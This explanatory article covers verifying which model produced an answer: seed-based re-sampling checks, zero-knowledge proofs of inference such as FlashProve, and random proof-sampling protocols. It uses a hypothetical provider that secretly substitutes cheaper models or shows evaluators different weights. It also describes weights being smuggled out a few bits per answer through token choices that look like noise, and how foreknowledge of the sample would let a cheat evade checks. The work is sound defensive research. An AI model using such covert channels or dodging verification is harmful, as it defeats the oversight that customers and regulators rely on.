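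*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks which model produced an answer by fixing the random numbers used to sample it. A service that samples words generates these numbers from a starting value, the seed. If the checker knows the seed, she can repeat the choices, and the words should match except where two candidates were almost tied. Given two 300-token answers, one from the claimed model and one from a 4-bit copy, the test ranks the copy's answer as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. The provider doesn't have to do any additional computing. Aldermoor's answer record would need a field for the seed, and the customer's nonce could serve as the seed so that Aldermoor couldn't choose a convenient one.

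Any tolerance leaves room for abuse. An intruder on Aldermoor's servers could smuggle the weights out a few bits per answer, through word choices that look like rounding noise. In 2025 Rinberg and colleagues reduced the information that could leak this way to less than 0.5% on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. That would slow the theft more than 200-fold but not stop it.

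### How a proof can cover a calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check an answer without having the weights or trusting an auditor. It is useful only if checking takes much less work than running the model, and a simple test for matrix multiplication shows how this is possible. Multiplying matrices of numbers accounts for most of a language model's work. Suppose a provider claims that $AB = C$, where each matrix has $n$ rows and columns. The checker picks a random list of numbers $r$ and tests whether

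$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

With $n = 5{,}000$, computing $AB$ the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, or 125 billion, while the test takes $3n^2$, or 75 million. If the numbers come from a finite set of $q$ values with suitable arithmetic, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/q$.

This checker still has to read all three matrices, but newer systems avoid that too. The provider records every intermediate result of the calculation and encodes the whole record so that one false step changes a large part of the encoded version. It commits to this version with a Merkle tree and reveals a few positions to the checker, which are enough because an error would show up in so many places. The provider must not know the positions before it commits, so the system derives them from a hash of the commitment.

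These proofs use exact integer arithmetic. They can reproduce a GPU's rounding, but this takes a lot of computation, so designers usually convert the model to integers first.

### FlashProve

Researchers at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare applied this approach to a large model in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces their system, FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model once and then prove individual answers. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

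The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. For each request, it repeats the calculation, records the multiplications, the rounding and the choice of experts, and produces a proof that every step followed the rules and used the committed weights. The customer checks this proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. The proof hides the weights, the intermediate results and which experts ran, but not the model's architecture.

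Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives these figures from the project's own performance guide, for one H100 with 24 processor cores:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests together | 221 to 226 seconds, or about 110 tokens a second |
| Proving one request alone | 17 tokens a second |
| Data the customer downloads once | About 6.5 MB |
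| Proof for one request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

The last row shows that an ordinary computer can check a proof almost as quickly as a powerful one. The computation needed to produce a proof depends on the number of active parameters, so a model of the same total size that used all its parameters for every token would need far more.

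智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, explains that the figure of 110 tokens a second counts all 1,024 tokens in each request's window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checks only one output token, the one directly after the prompt. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checks 24 output tokens in about 223 seconds, or one every nine seconds.

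The researchers also tested proofs that covered every token of the reply. These took no measurable extra time, probably because the calculation already runs through the whole window. The speed was about 39 reply tokens a second. So one proof can cover a complete answer if the prompt and answer together fit into 1,024 tokens.

The usual figure of 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference comes from a comparison with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. The ratio was about 72 for batches of 24 requests and about 94 at vLLM's highest tested load. 智东西 reports that the comparison was with vLLM's prefill stage, in which the model reads existing text. Writing an answer takes more GPU time per token than reading one, so the true multiple should be lower for a request with a long answer.

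### What the proof leaves open

FlashProve proves that each token it checks had the highest score in an integer version of the model. But commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, and many pick tokens at random from the likely candidates. In an example from Anthropic, the floating-point model gives a cooking time of 7 minutes, while the integer model gives 8. A provider that served the 7-minute answer could not prove it, even though it had used the right weights.

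Aldermoor could avoid this problem by serving the integer model and always taking the highest-scoring word, but its answers might get worse or more repetitive. The checker could instead tolerate some failures, but then, as with recomputation, she could miss a few substituted answers among the innocent failures.

FlashProve's context window is also very short, at 1,024 tokens. Leading models accept hundreds of thousands, and a 600-word system prompt would fill most of FlashProve's window. The insurance customer's question about flood damage would fit, but probably not the policy he wants the model to read.

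Since the provider generates the proof after sending the answer, a customer may act on a false answer before the check fails. An intruder who leaks secrets through the model's answers will also have succeeded by then. If the provider produced the proof in a batch, a program that makes payments would have to wait several minutes for it.

Claude helped build FlashProve, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team proved the main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the paper, the Lean description and the running code are three separate things, and that the team doesn't promise they match. FlashProve has two checking programs, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. They agreed on every test proof, but only the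 Lean program has a formal guarantee that it accepts nothing outside the security theorem. It would be sensible to run the Lean program in a dispute about an important answer.

The program that generates proofs has no such guarantee. An error there shouldn't let a false answer past a correct checker, but it might reveal something about the weights. The team also hasn't formally proved that batched proofs keep the weights secret. This should matter more to a company that guards its weights closely than to its customers.

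FlashProve relies on hash functions, so doubts about elliptic curves don't affect it, and Anthropic considers it safe against quantum computers. Its designers aimed for 128-bit security.

### Other proof systems

Progress has been fast. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token on one processor core for Llama-3 8B, a model one-fiftieth the size of Maverick. VerInf, an open-source system, was the first to prove Maverick, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same time for the earlier record. VerInf's proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's, and took 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. Part of the speed difference comes from the hardware, since VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much weaker than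 an H100.

The Israeli company Attestable announced a system in August 2026 and has published results for Gemma 4 31B. According to noze, the system accepts 16,000 tokens, many more than FlashProve, but also uses integer arithmetic, and the company calls its measurements alpha results. DeepProve, another 2026 system, proves every token a model generates for a prompt, which FlashProve did only in its additional test.

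Anchuri and colleagues' protocol of March 2026 requires less computation. As in the other systems, the provider commits to the record of the calculation with a Merkle tree. The provider then reveals only the entries along a few random paths from the answer back to the prompt. In tests on Llama-2-7B and on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, this cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

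The saving makes detection less certain, because a path can miss a false entry when nothing spreads the error over the rest of the record. The method works against a provider that swaps in an unrelated model, whose internal numbers would differ almost everywhere, but it gives much less protection against someone who changes one step near the end. Anchuri and colleagues intend it for services that answer many requests and face a penalty if caught, since repeated checks make detection more likely.

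| System | Largest model named here | What the checker examines | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf | 400 billion parameters | The full calculation for 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours on a desktop machine |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | One reply token or all of them, within 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per request in batches of 24, on an H100 |
| Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Random paths through the calculation | Milliseconds |

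### Proving an evaluation

Researchers applied such proofs to test results before the proofs could handle large models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proved that models with secret weights had achieved a stated score on public test data. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. FlashProve also produces zkSNARKs.

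FlashProve suits an evaluation report better than a busy chat service because a report has few answers to prove. Suppose Aldermoor's model had a design like Maverick's, and each dangerous request and its answer together fitted into 1,024 tokens. Proving all 1,000 answers would take one H100 about 2.6 hours. The proofs would total 18.8 GB, and a regulator could check them in under five hours on one computer. If Aldermoor had invented some of the refusals, it couldn't produce proofs for them.

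The regulator would still have to judge whether the 970 supposed refusals were refusals. Proofs also don't stop Aldermoor from publishing only its best run, so advance registration remains necessary.

Anthropic suggests using proofs to show that a model tried to do something and failed. Before releasing a software patch, for example, a company might prove that a particular model had generated at least a million tokens looking for flaws in it without finding any. At 39 reply tokens a second, a million tokens would take one H100 about seven hours. But the company could run the model twice, find a flaw in one attempt, and publish only the proofs of the other. A proof shows that a calculation took place but can't rule out others. The same limit applies if regulators use proofs to confirm that a company's chips are serving customers, because the company could be training a stronger model on other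 chips.

### What Anthropic has deployed

In a 19 October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had met its commitment to "signing" model outputs. It had built a prototype that runs on production inference and checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights.

While developing it, the company also began signing all its internal token traffic. The signatures had caught "one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". A signature on this traffic can show that somebody altered the text between machines, but not which model wrote it, so the check against the weights matters more.

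The update doesn't explain how that check works. The check is unlikely to use FlashProve, given the limit of 1,024 tokens and the cost. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks "provable inference" suggests a narrower approach than it needs. The company says it aims to protect its own stream of tokens from tampering, and recomputation inside the company would be enough for that. The update mentions no signature or proof that customers can check. If Anthropic itself decided to serve a different model, people outside the company couldn't detect it with the system the update describes.

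### Signing everything and proving a sample

A provider that can't afford to prove every answer can still sign every answer and prove a few. Suppose Aldermoor has substituted $k$ answers and that each answer has a probability $p$ of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the substitutes is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing a proof and Aldermoor has substituted 1,000 answers, the chance that at least one of those substituted answers needs a proof is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. If a proof takes 72 times as much computing as inference, proofs add $0.001 \times 72$, or 7.2%, to the computing used for inference. At the higher ratio of 94, they add 9.4%.

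| Share of answers proved | Extra computing at 72 times | 1 substitute | 1,000 substitutes | 10,000 substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 72% | 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Aldermoor serves a billion answers a day, so proving 0.1% of them would take a million proofs a day. That would occupy about 108 H100s and produce 18.8 TB of data a day. The commitment to the weights would last 16 days at that rate, or about 23 minutes if Aldermoor proved every answer.

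Much smaller samples are enough to expose a company that substitutes models to save money. If Aldermoor sent 1% of its requests to a cheaper model, a random sample of 500 answers would have a 99.3% chance ($1 - 0.99^{500}$) of including at least one from that model. One H100 could generate proofs for 500 answers in less than 80 minutes.

An intruder who alters a single reply to a bank has a 99.9% chance of escaping a check of one in 1,000 randomly chosen replies. For requests like this, the customer should be able to ask for a proof, and perhaps pay for it.

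All these figures assume that Aldermoor can't predict the sample. If it knows in advance which answers it will have to prove, it can use the genuine model for those and the cheap one for the rest. Signatures prevent this if things happen in the right order:

1. Aldermoor answers each request and signs a record that fixes the weights, the prompt and the answer.
2. Every second, it puts the records in a Merkle tree and enters the signed root in a public log.
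3. Only then does an independent source publish a random number $R$.
4. Everyone hashes $R$ together with each record they hold. If the result falls in the lowest 0.1% of possible values, Aldermoor owes a proof for that record.
5. Aldermoor supplies the proof by a deadline. A missing proof counts as a failed one.

Aldermoor has already signed the selected answer, so it can't substitute a better one or respond to a failed check by denying that it sent the original. It also can't keep changing a record until the record escapes selection, because $R$ doesn't exist yet when Aldermoor logs the root. The last rule is necessary because a company that had used the wrong model would otherwise blame a broken server.

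Random proofs therefore raise the chance of discovery, which a signature alone can't do.

Recomputation can replace the proofs in step 5. It costs about as much as the original inference or less, so for the price of proving 0.1% of answers, an auditor could recompute 7% or more of them. Recomputation is the better choice for Aldermoor's public weights unless customers want to check answers without hiring an auditor or buying GPUs. Proofs are worth the extra cost mainly when the weights are secret.

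*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds checks to methods that already hide the customer's input from the provider. On one pass through Llama-2-7B, these checks were about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof. But hiding the input adds a large overhead, so the approach makes most sense for customers who need that privacy anyway.

The same commitment can connect an evaluation to the public service. Tarnwick could demand proofs for the answers it receives during its test, and customers could demand them for a sample of theirs. If both sets of proofs pass under one commitment, Aldermoor has used the same weights for both, without having to reveal them to Tarnwick or the customers. Aldermoor could then no longer run a more cautious set of weights for Tarnwick than for its customers.

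Aldermoor could still give Tarnwick a different system prompt. FlashProve's checker needs the complete input, including any instructions that Aldermoor placed before the customer's question. If Aldermoor keeps these instructions secret, the customer can't check the proof. Aldermoor would have to publish them, or somebody would have to extend the system to prove answers when the customer has only a commitment to the system prompt.
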